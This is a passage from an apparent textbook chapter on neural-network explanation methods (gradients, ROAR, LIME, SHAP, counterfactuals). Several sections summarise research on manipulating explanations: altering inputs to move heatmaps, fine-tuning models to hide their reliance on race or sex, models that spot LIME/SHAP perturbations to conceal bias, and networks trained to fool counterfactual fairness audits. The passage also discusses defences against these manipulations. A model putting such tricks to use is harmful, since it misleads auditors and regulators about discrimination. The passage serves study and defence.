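In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for changes to an image that people can't see and that move the heatmap without changing the predicted label. They tested three methods (gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT) on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. Even random noise too faint to see left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in place on average, and changes designed to move the heatmap disrupted it far more. In one photograph of a lorry, the researchers moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the lorry. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to shift, but they could still be shifted.

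Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing the new map in advance. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its explanation matched that of a cat, and they made another explanation display a message that it had been manipulated. The attack worked on six methods, including LRP, each tested on 100 images. The classifications stayed the same, and the network's outputs barely changed.

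The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ from earlier in this section shows how this is possible. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (1.00, 1.01) and (0, 1) at (1.01, 1.00), so the feature that matters switches from the first to the second while the output stays at 1. A ReLU network has many such kinks, and a tiny step across some of them can change the gradient's direction without changing the output. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the curvature of the surface of equal output limits how much a normalised gradient map can change. They therefore compute the explanation from a copy of the network in which a smooth curve replaces each ReLU. This brought the manipulated maps back towards the originals, but the explanation then describes the smoothed copy, which differs slightly from the network that made the prediction.

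Ghorbani and colleagues note that the gradient is correct for both the original image and the altered one, and that the maps differ because the network responds differently near each. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) also argues that common measures of robustness unfairly penalise changes in attributions. The attacks do not prove that gradients are unfaithful, but they do show that a gradient map may hold only for one exact image. A doctor should therefore not assume that the map for one scan would hold for a second scan of the same patient.

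Someone who controls a model can change its explanations for all inputs at once. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) trained existing image networks further to alter their explanations. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, and the new explanations were misleading across the whole validation set. Changing one method's heatmaps often changed those of other methods. Grad-CAM was also vulnerable, although it had passed the randomization tests. In a model that predicts income, the researchers made race and sex, which had received high scores, appear unimportant without any real loss of accuracy. A regulator who sees only the final model and its heatmaps could miss such bias. Some individual predictions may have changed too.

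### Deleting the features with the highest scores

Nobody knows the right heatmap in advance, so researchers often test faithfulness by deletion. They replace the highest-scoring pixels with grey, black or another filler and run the network again. If the map is faithful, the score of the predicted class should fall quickly.

Accuracy may also fall because a photograph full of grey dots is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail on it even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and the accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%. Most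 of the information was therefore still there, and the first network had failed mainly because the pictures were unlike those it was trained on.

Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), builds on this result. The researchers compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image, train new networks from scratch, and measure how far accuracy falls. They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. A ranking that put those four last looked good without retraining, because accuracy fell early. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the informative features began to be removed, which showed that the ranking was bad.

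On three large sets of photographs, removing the pixels chosen using gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, was no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the scores before averaging them and one that uses their variance, did far better than random selection.

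Retraining solves the problem of strange images, but the new network is not the one that made the prediction, and it can learn to use features that the original ignored. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network used only one, a faithful map marks that pixel, but a network retrained without it can rely on the other and lose no accuracy. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label disappears from the data, which is only indirectly related to what the original network used.

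*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that blurring finished heatmaps improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the network. The reason seems to be the shape of the deleted area. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after deleting a random half of the pixels, but 28% after deleting one random rectangle of the same size. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' advantage may have come from the shape of the maps.

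### Tests that disagree

Without retraining, the deletion test again requires a choice of what replaces the deleted pixels, which is the baseline problem. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the test on more than 15 methods with over 2,000 images and found that the ranking of methods depended heavily on the replacement. They prove that this happens even for linear models. For example, for $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 5), setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 3 for $x_1$ and by 5 for $x_2$, so methods that rank $x_2$ first score better, such as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. If the test instead adds the same amount of noise to either feature, the output changes three times as much for $x_1$, so the plain gradient, which ranks $x_1$ first, scores better.

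Insertion, the reverse test, starts with only filler and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but 80% of the score came from images unlike the training data. None of the common fillers both removed the information and left a natural image. Picard and colleagues propose making a filler for each network, using an image that the network's last layers treat as empty. This improves the trade-off between these two goals but does not eliminate it.

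Different definitions of faithfulness can also contradict each other, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove for three common measures. Two of them apply to explanations that pick out a few words. Sufficiency asks how much of the model's score survives when only those words remain, and comprehensiveness asks how much the score falls when they are gone. Suppose a model gives the review "not bad, fun" a 90% chance of being positive, and gives these chances to parts of it:

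| Explanation | Score with only this word | Score without this word |
|---|---|---|
| "fun" | 80% | 70% |
| "not" | 40% | 50% |

"Fun" is the better explanation by sufficiency, because the word alone keeps most of the score, but "not" is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score more. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an evaluator must justify the choice of measure by the explanation's purpose. Some measures also favour certain methods by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that one such measure checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the output, which every method with the completeness property passes automatically.

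Recent comparisons have not produced a clear winner. *Playing the network backward* (2026) includes these results for four of the methods:

| Method | Highest-scoring pixel lies on the object | Deletion test, first version (lower is better) | Deletion test, second version (lower is better) | Average change under small disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 56% | 6.33 | 5.91 | 1.07 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 64% | 6.27 | 5.83 | 0.95 |
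| DeepLIFT | 73% | 5.97 | 5.29 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 79% | 6.05 | 5.17 | 0.60 |

Integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient on the deletion tests, but by less than the margin of error. DeepLIFT had the best score on one version of the tests and SmoothGrad on the other. A poor score in the first column does not necessarily mean that a map is unfaithful, because a network may rely on the background. For example, a faithful map of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would highlight the snow and score badly in that column.

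Researchers now also apply these methods to features inside language models, where they can change a feature directly and measure the effect on the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features. The size of the integrated-gradients scores correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. The signs of the scores did not reliably show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. Better methods may bring the scores closer to the measured effects, but mathematical results covered in a later section limit what gradients can reveal about a model's behaviour away from the input.

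## Explaining a prediction by altering the input: LIME and Shapley values

Gradients and relevance propagation need access to a network's weights. A lender that rents a classifier from another company may only be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, can work with only this access. They alter the input many times, record how the output changes, and use the results to give each feature a score.

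### LIME step by step

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea. Suppose a classifier predicts that an online post is about atheism. LIME explains the prediction in four steps:

1. It makes several thousand altered copies of the post by deleting words at random. For a photograph, it greys out patches of similar pixels. For a table of numbers, it can add random noise to each value.
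2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher for copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few words. The coefficients of these words are their scores.

The linear model $g$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

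where $f$ is the classifier, $z$ is an altered copy, $D(x,z)$ is its distance from the original $x$, and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. With 5,000 copies, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

This is how Ribeiro and colleagues found the shortcut in the posts about Christianity and atheism. LIME gave high scores to "Posting" and "Host", which come from the header lines. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

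LIME cannot explain some kinds of behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches will not show why, because the tone covers the whole picture. A straight line may also fit the model badly close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

### The width of the neighbourhood

The width $\sigma$ determines how far a copy can be from the input and still affect the explanation. Suppose the input to the saturated function from the previous section is $x = 2$, and the copies are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The output is 0 for the first copy and 1 for the others. With a width of 0.5, the copy at 0 has almost no weight, so the fitted line is flat. With a width of 5, all the copies count, and the line has a slope of about 0.2. Both results are correct, but they describe changes to $x$ of different sizes,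 small for the narrow width and large for the wide one.

For tables, LIME's neighbourhood width usually defaults to $0.75\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of features. The width therefore depends on the number of features, not on how quickly the model's behaviour changes around the input.

Two runs with the same width can also differ, because LIME draws its copies at random. A post with 15 different words has 32,768 possible copies, and a run with 5,000 samples covers at most about 15% of them. If two words have nearly equal scores, their order may change between runs, or one may drop out of the short list. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook the uncertainty in its explanations. Drawing more copies reduces the random variation but doesn't help with the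 choice of width.

### The Shapley value

A simpler approach starts from the average prediction and fills in the input's features one at a time. Saqr and López-Pernas, in *Individualized Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, do this for a student with a predicted grade of 64.9, compared with an average prediction of 68.5. Contributing rarely to the course forum lowered the predicted grade by 2.8 points, and contributing irregularly lowered it by another 2.3. However, these numbers depend on the order of the features, and no order is the obvious choice.

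The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a prediction, the members are the features, and the value $v(S)$ of a set of features $S$ is the model's average output when only those features are known. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^R)\big],$$

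where $R$ runs over all $M!$ orders of the features and $S_i^R$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in order $R$.

Suppose a model multiplies two features, $f = x_1 x_2$, and each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. We want to explain the output of 1 at the input (1, 1). If we know neither feature, the average output is 0.25, because only one of the four equally likely inputs gives 1. If we know that one feature is 1, the average is 0.5. If we know that both are 1, the output is 1.

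| Order | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The two scores add up to 0.75, which is the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.25.

### How SHAP approximates it

With $M$ features there are $2^M$ sets to evaluate, or more than a billion for 30 features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Their general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to altered copies as LIME does, but it weights a copy that keeps $k$ of the $M$ original features by

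$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

With four features, copies that keep one or three of them get a weight of 0.25, and copies that keep two get 0.125. LIME, by contrast, gives little weight to a copy that has lost most of the original features. The formula gives infinite weight when $k = 0$ or $k = M$, so the linear model must match the average output and the actual prediction exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression gives the Shapley values. In practice, Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the possible sets of features, so its scores are estimates.

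Most models cannot run with features missing, so Kernel SHAP fills the gaps with values from a set of background records and averages the outputs. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) explains that the resulting score is the average of the scores computed for each background record separately. In the coin example, a background of (0, 0) gives each feature 0.5. A background of (0, 1) differs from the input only in $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. With (1, 0), $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1, and with (1, 1), both get 0. The average over all four is again 0.375 each. The scores therefore depend on the choice of background, just as integrated gradients scores depend on the choice of baseline.

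Faster versions exist for particular kinds of models. TreeSHAP, for example, uses the structure of decision trees and so does not need to sample.

### What the axioms guarantee

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
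- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score does not fall.

LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three. Other sets of axioms lead to the Shapley value, and *ESENSC* (2026) uses a related set to derive a different score that is faster to compute.

The proof covers how to divide the credit once $v$ is fixed, but not which $v$ to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different choices give very different scores for the same prediction, and concluded that the uniqueness result is meaningless in practice. That is a little too strong, since the result still rules out other ways of dividing the credit for a given $v$. But a lender can't defend a particular set of scores as the only one mathematically possible.

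### Features that the model never uses

The main disagreement about $v$ concerns features that depend on each other. Suppose a model's output is $f = x_1$, where $x_1$ is a fair coin, and the data contain a second feature $x_2$ that is an exact copy of $x_1$ but that the model never uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this example to compare two ways of treating missing features.

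The observational version averages over the records that match the known features. If we know that $x_2 = 1$, then $x_1$ must also be 1, so the average output rises from 0.5 to 1. The interventional version sets $x_2$ to 1 and draws $x_1$ from the whole population, so the average stays at 0.5. For the input (1, 1), this gives:

| Known features | Observational average | Interventional average |
|---|---|---|
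| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of $x_1$** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Score of $x_2$** | **0.25** | **0** |

In the observational version, $x_2$ gets credit of 0.5 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, for an average of 0.25. In the interventional version, $x_2$ never changes the model's average output, so its score is 0. Many papers call these versions conditional and marginal, respectively. They agree when the features are independent, as in the example with two coins.

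Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version because they think an explanation should describe how the model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. Changing $x_2$ alone would not change the output, so in their view $x_2$ should get no credit. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the observational version and used the interventional one as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues think the interventional version should have been the definition.

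Critics object that the interventional version runs the model on impossible inputs. In the example, it uses the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the two features are always equal. This does no harm when the model is $f = x_1$. But the model $h = x_1 x_2$ gives the same output as $f$ for every real record, and its interventional scores are 0.25 each instead of 0.5 and 0. The difference comes entirely from inputs that never occur, where training did not constrain the model's output. The observational scores are the same for both models.

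Observational scores can also reveal proxies. A lender can remove race from its data and still discriminate through postcodes, and race can receive an observational score even though the model never uses it as an input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same effect in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received an observational score because it is correlated with the inputs.

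Chen and colleagues, who include both creators of SHAP, argue that the right version depends on the purpose. In one test, they trained a model on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set the top features one by one to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. For a linear model, however, an interventional score is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average, so the test strongly favored this version. The test shows that interventional scores suit people who want to know how the model would respond to a change, but not that they are better in general.

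The other test used gene activity in leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, and checked how many of the 40 genes ranked near the top. The observational version found more of them because it shares credit among correlated genes. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments cares more about the disease than about which gene the model happened to pick. But the researchers could also get the interventional version to share credit by training a model that uses correlated genes together.

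The dispute was still open in 2026. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the interventional version dominates in recent work and in the most common software, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational version standard. The observational version is harder to compute because it requires estimating how the missing features depend on the known ones, for every set of features. The second paper makes these estimates with large models pretrained on tables. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a compromise that computes interventional scores using only plausible combinations of features. For a refused applicant who wants to know what the lender's model did with her data, the interventional version seems the better choice, provided the model's behaviour on unrealistic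 inputs does not distort the scores.

### The critique by Kumar and colleagues

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the problems go beyond this choice. One is that observational scores depend on which features the analyst includes. In the model $x_1 x_2$ with two independent coins, each feature scored 0.375. If we add a third feature that is an exact copy of $x_2$, the score of $x_1$ rises to 0.417, and $x_2$ and its copy get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. The model's predictions are the same, but $x_1$ now looks more important than $x_2$ and its copy combined. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about a sensitive feature because only one of them included a proxy for it.

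One remedy is to use only orders in which causes come before their effects. The copy then gets no credit if it is known to be an effect of $x_2$. Kumar and colleagues object that this makes the scores depend on the analyst's knowledge of causes, which is often very limited.

Their other mathematical objection applies to both versions. Suppose two independent features have an average of zero and the model multiplies them. At $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, the output is 1 and each feature gets a score of 0.5. Equal credit is reasonable in one sense, because setting either feature to its average would reduce the output to zero. But the scores do not show that raising $x_2$ by 0.1 would double the output, while raising $x_1$ by 0.1 would increase it by only 1%.

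A high Shapley value can also mislead a person about what to change. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with $x = 1$ has an output of 2. Since the average output is 0, the Shapley value of $x$ is also 2. She might conclude that a higher $x$ would improve her result, but her output is already at its maximum, and any change in $x$ would lower it.

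Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that there is no single correct score by arguing that each of the two versions is meaningful for the right purpose. This does not help the person in the last example, who needs to know what would happen if she changed $x$. A Shapley value is an average and was not designed to show that.

### How a model can hide its bias

LIME and SHAP can also produce misleading explanations because they use artificial inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminate when given real people's records but behave harmlessly when given altered copies. This works because another classifier can often distinguish the copies from real records. An explanation based mostly on the copies then describes the harmless behaviour.

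The researchers tested this on COMPAS and two other data sets, about crime rates and loans. The underlying models used only race, or only sex for the loans. In the COMPAS experiment, LIME ranked an invented, irrelevant feature first for every test case, and race's score fell from −0.42 to 0 in one example. Changing LIME's width did not prevent the deception. The deception worked less often on Kernel SHAP, where race lost first place in 84% of the COMPAS cases when the harmless behaviour depended on one invented feature, and in 67% when it depended on two.

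The models that fooled SHAP also discriminated less consistently than those that fooled LIME. They made the same prediction as the openly discriminatory model in 91% of the COMPAS cases and 75% of the cases in the crime data, while the models that fooled LIME did so in every case.

An auditor can get around the trick by looking at the model's predictions for real people. A simple table would have revealed that the COMPAS model predicted a high risk for African-American defendants and a low risk for everyone else. Subtler discrimination would be harder to find this way, because predictions may differ between groups for other reasons. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of attack. The attack should also be harder to carry out against the observational version of SHAP if that version's altered copies are realistic, because they would be harder to distinguish from real records.

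### Anchors and guaranteed rules

LIME's developers proposed another method, called anchors, in 2018. An anchor is a rule that almost always keeps the prediction the same when the other features change. For a refused applicant, an anchor might be "if income is below $20,000 and there are two missed payments, the model refuses". In the example $f = x_1 x_2$, the rule "$x_1 = 0$" is an anchor for the input (0, 1), because the output is 0 whatever $x_2$ is. At (1, 1), the rule "$x_1 = 1$" is not an anchor, because the output stays at 1 only half the time.

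Anchors show more clearly than LIME where an explanation applies, since anyone can check whether a new case meets the rule's conditions. But the method estimates from samples how often a rule holds, so it may miss exceptions. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, prefer abductive explanations, which logic software can prove to hold for every possible input. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, where removing any feature would lose the guarantee.

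### Irrelevant features with high scores

Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that an irrelevant feature can get the highest Shapley value.

Their example has four features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. The values $x_2 = x_3 = x_4 = 0$ guarantee this output whatever $x_1$ is, and they are the only abductive explanation. Changing any one of these three features would change the output to 1, but changing $x_1$ would not. Yet if all 16 inputs are equally likely, $x_1$ has a Shapley value of 0.172, while each of the others has −0.120.

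The score of $x_1$ comes from inputs other than the one being explained. Only three of the 16 inputs give an output of 1, and all three have $x_1 = 0$. Learning that $x_1 = 0$ therefore doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The features are independent here, so switching between the observational and interventional versions would not change the scores.

The researchers checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. This happened in about 10% of individual predictions, and an irrelevant feature had the single highest score in about 0.16%. Trained models are not a random selection of such functions, so these figures do not show how common the problem is in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals can occur with any number of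 features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) finds similar failures in models that predict a number, even when the output can't change abruptly.

Whether this refutes Shapley values depends on what the scores are supposed to mean. Camburu regards two perspectives as equally valid: Shapley values average a feature's importance over a neighbourhood of inputs, while a minimal sufficient set concerns only the one input. In the example, $x_1 = 0$ does matter in one way, because if $x_1$ were 1, no change to the other features could affect the output. The Shapley value is therefore not a mathematical mistake, but someone who sees $x_1$ at the top of a chart will probably mistake it for the main reason for this prediction.

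The critics have since moved from rejecting Shapley values to repairing them. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the choice of $v$ and propose new versions based on whether the prediction stays the same. For example, $v(S)$ can be 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ then get one third each, and $x_1$ gets 0. The paper also describes a small change to the SHAP software that removes some of the known failures with almost no loss of speed. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, developed the approach into a tool called nuSHAP, with encouraging preliminary results. However, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the original SHAP is still growing in popularity.

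The repaired scores also have drawbacks. With the all-or-nothing choice of $v$, they no longer measure how far each feature moved the output from its average. Proving that some features guarantee a prediction can take far too long for a large network. The guarantee must hold for every possible combination of features, including ones that never occur, so a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can affect these scores too.

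## Explaining a prediction by what would have changed it

A refused loan applicant may care more about what would have got her the loan than about how much each feature contributed to the refusal. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of her application that the model would have approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who is told that she would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000. They suggest that such explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. The EU's highest court has since said that telling people how variations in their personal data would have changed a result might be a suitable explanation.

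A prediction also depends on the examples the model learned from, so one can ask whether the prediction would have changed if a particular example had been missing from the training data. Methods that estimate this are called training-data attribution methods, and later parts of this section cover them.

### The smallest change to the input

For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input $x'$ that solves

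$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The squared term is large when the output is far from the target, and $d(x, x')$ is the distance between the original input and the altered one. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In practice, the program solves for $x'$ repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. The model's weights stay fixed during this search. The same software can also do ordinary training, which adjusts the weights instead of the input.

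Suppose a lender scores each applicant by adding twice her income, in tens of thousands of dollars, to three times her years in her current job, and approves the loan if the score is at least 20. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has been in her job for 2 years scores 10 + 6 = 16, which is 4 points short. She would have been approved with an income of $70,000, or with another year and four months in the job.

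The nearest approved application by straight-line distance changes both income and years. The score rises fastest when income and years increase in the ratio 2 to 3. A step of $t$ in that direction adds $2t$ to income and $3t$ to years, which raises the score by $13t$. She needs 4 more points, so $t = 4/13$. That means adding about 0.62 to income and 0.92 to years, or roughly $6,200 and eleven months.

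The program gets closer to this answer as $\lambda$ increases. If $d$ is the squared straight-line distance, the best altered application scores 18.3 with $\lambda = 0.1$, 19.7 with $\lambda = 1$ and 19.97 with $\lambda = 10$.

### Why one refusal has many counterfactuals

The lender approves every application with a score of 20 or more, so infinitely many changes would have got the applicant her loan. Which one is nearest depends on how the program measures distance. If the lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands, and adjusts its formula so that every score and decision stays the same, the nearest change becomes about $88 more in income and 16 months more in the job, which is very different advice for the applicant.

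Wachter and colleagues avoid this dependence on units by dividing the change in each feature by how much the feature typically varies:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, the median distance of people's values from the middle value. If it is 2 for income and 1 for years, raising income alone gives a distance of 2/2 = 1, waiting in the job gives 1.33, and the combined change gives 0.31 + 0.92 = 1.23. The $20,000 raise alone is now the nearest change. Adding up absolute changes tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to understand.

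The choice of distance strongly affected the results of an experiment with real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then computed how each of five students' records would have had to differ for the network to predict an average grade. With plain squared distance, and with race restricted to the two values in the data, one student's altered record had a grade average of −1.6 and another's had 8.4. With the distance above, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed to between 32 and 36.

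For both Black students among the five, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that does not change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many ways to change the result. A lender could therefore hide a model's dependence on race by showing applicants only the counterfactuals that do not mention it.

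Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, since the nearest one may not be the most useful. Their program starts its search from several random points and can offer the different solutions it finds as alternatives. The loan applicant could then choose between earning more and waiting. But a long list would be hard to use, and someone still has to decide which changes to include.

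### Changes that people cannot make

Nobody can follow advice to change their race. A program can avoid such advice by searching only over features that a person can influence. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, credit Ustun, Spangher and Liu with introducing actionable recourse, which means changes a person could make to get a better decision. The model can still use a feature that the search excludes, though. If the law students' counterfactuals could change only exam scores, the advice would be more practical but would no longer reveal the model's dependence on race.

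Even a feature that people can influence may be hard to change on its own. Suppose the applicant gets her $20,000 raise by moving to a new employer. Her years in the job reset to zero, and her score falls to 14 + 0 = 14. Features can also improve together. If her present employer gives her a $5,000 raise every year, she needs to wait only one year, because her score will then be 11 + 9 = 20. The formula for the nearest counterfactual misses both effects because it treats the features as independent.

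Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that accurate models of cause and effect are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also point out that independence is a reasonable assumption when an applicant is checking her records for mistakes. If the lender recorded her income as $50,000 when she earns $70,000, she can find the error directly from the counterfactual, and correcting it doesn't change how long she has been in her job. The argument is much weaker when she wants to know what to do next.

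A change that alters the prediction also may not alter the outcome being predicted. In another experiment, Wachter and colleagues used a model that predicts the risk of diabetes. For one woman, the counterfactual was that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. This is true of the model, but it does not show that treatment to bring her insulin to that level would change her risk of diabetes, because the model may use insulin only as a sign of something else.

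The smallest change to a photograph that alters its label is often useless as an explanation, because it may be a pattern of tiny pixel changes that makes the image slightly unlike any real photograph. Wachter and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals for images will not be reliable until researchers can better describe what makes an image realistic.

### Advice that lapses when the model changes

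The loan applicant may need a year or more to follow the lender's advice, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Suppose the new model multiplies income by 1.5 and years by 4, and still requires a score of 20. Both models reject her original application, which scores 15.5 under the new one. If she reapplies with an income of $70,000 and 2 years in the job, she scores 18.5 under the new model, and the lender refuses her again even though she followed its advice.

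The nearest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to a change of model because it only just meets the old requirement. A larger change would leave a safety margin but require more from the applicant. The lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then have to approve some loans that its new model rates as too risky.

Slack and colleagues cite two studies of this problem. Rawal and colleagues found that counterfactual advice can become invalid when the population changes. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that advice based on one model may not hold for another equally good model, so the advice can depend on the same arbitrary choice of model as the prediction.

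A counterfactual may not hold for nearby inputs, even under the same model. With the lender's simple rule, any income above $70,000 would also be enough, but a complicated model might approve an applicant at $70,000 and refuse the same applicant at $71,000. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove that counterfactuals are informative about a model only if there is a limit on how abruptly its output can change.

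### How a lender can hide cheap advice

Auditors sometimes compare how much refused applicants from different groups would have to change to get a loan. If refused women need much larger changes than refused men, the model may be unfair even if both groups have the same approval rate. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can train a model that passes this audit but still makes it easy for one group to get approval.

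Many programs look for counterfactuals by taking small steps that each improve the objective. Such a search can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but far from the best one. The researchers trained neural networks so that searches starting from applicants' real records ended at solutions about equally far away for both groups. They also trained each network so that making the same small change to every record in the favoured group led the search to a much closer solution. In their example, the developer changes a male applicant's age by half a year.

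They tested four search methods on data about loans and about violent crime in US communities. Adding the hidden change shrank the required changes for the favoured group by a factor of about 2 to 20. In the most extreme case, the average distance to a counterfactual was 35.7 for communities that were mostly Black and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. With the hidden change, the distance for the other communities fell to 1.8. Accuracy was at most about three percentage points lower than for an ordinary network, and in some cases slightly higher.

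The fault lies mainly in the search, which misses a closer counterfactual that exists. A program that guarantees the nearest solution would avoid this. Starting the search elsewhere also helps. When the researchers trained a network to fool a search that begins at a random point, the hidden change reduced the distance by a factor of only 4.3, compared with 20 before. For a search that begins at a noisy copy of the person's record, the factor was 1.2, and the network's accuracy fell to 75%, compared with 81% for an ordinary network. From the beginning, Wachter and colleagues had recommended running the search from several random points.

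### Removing one example from the training data

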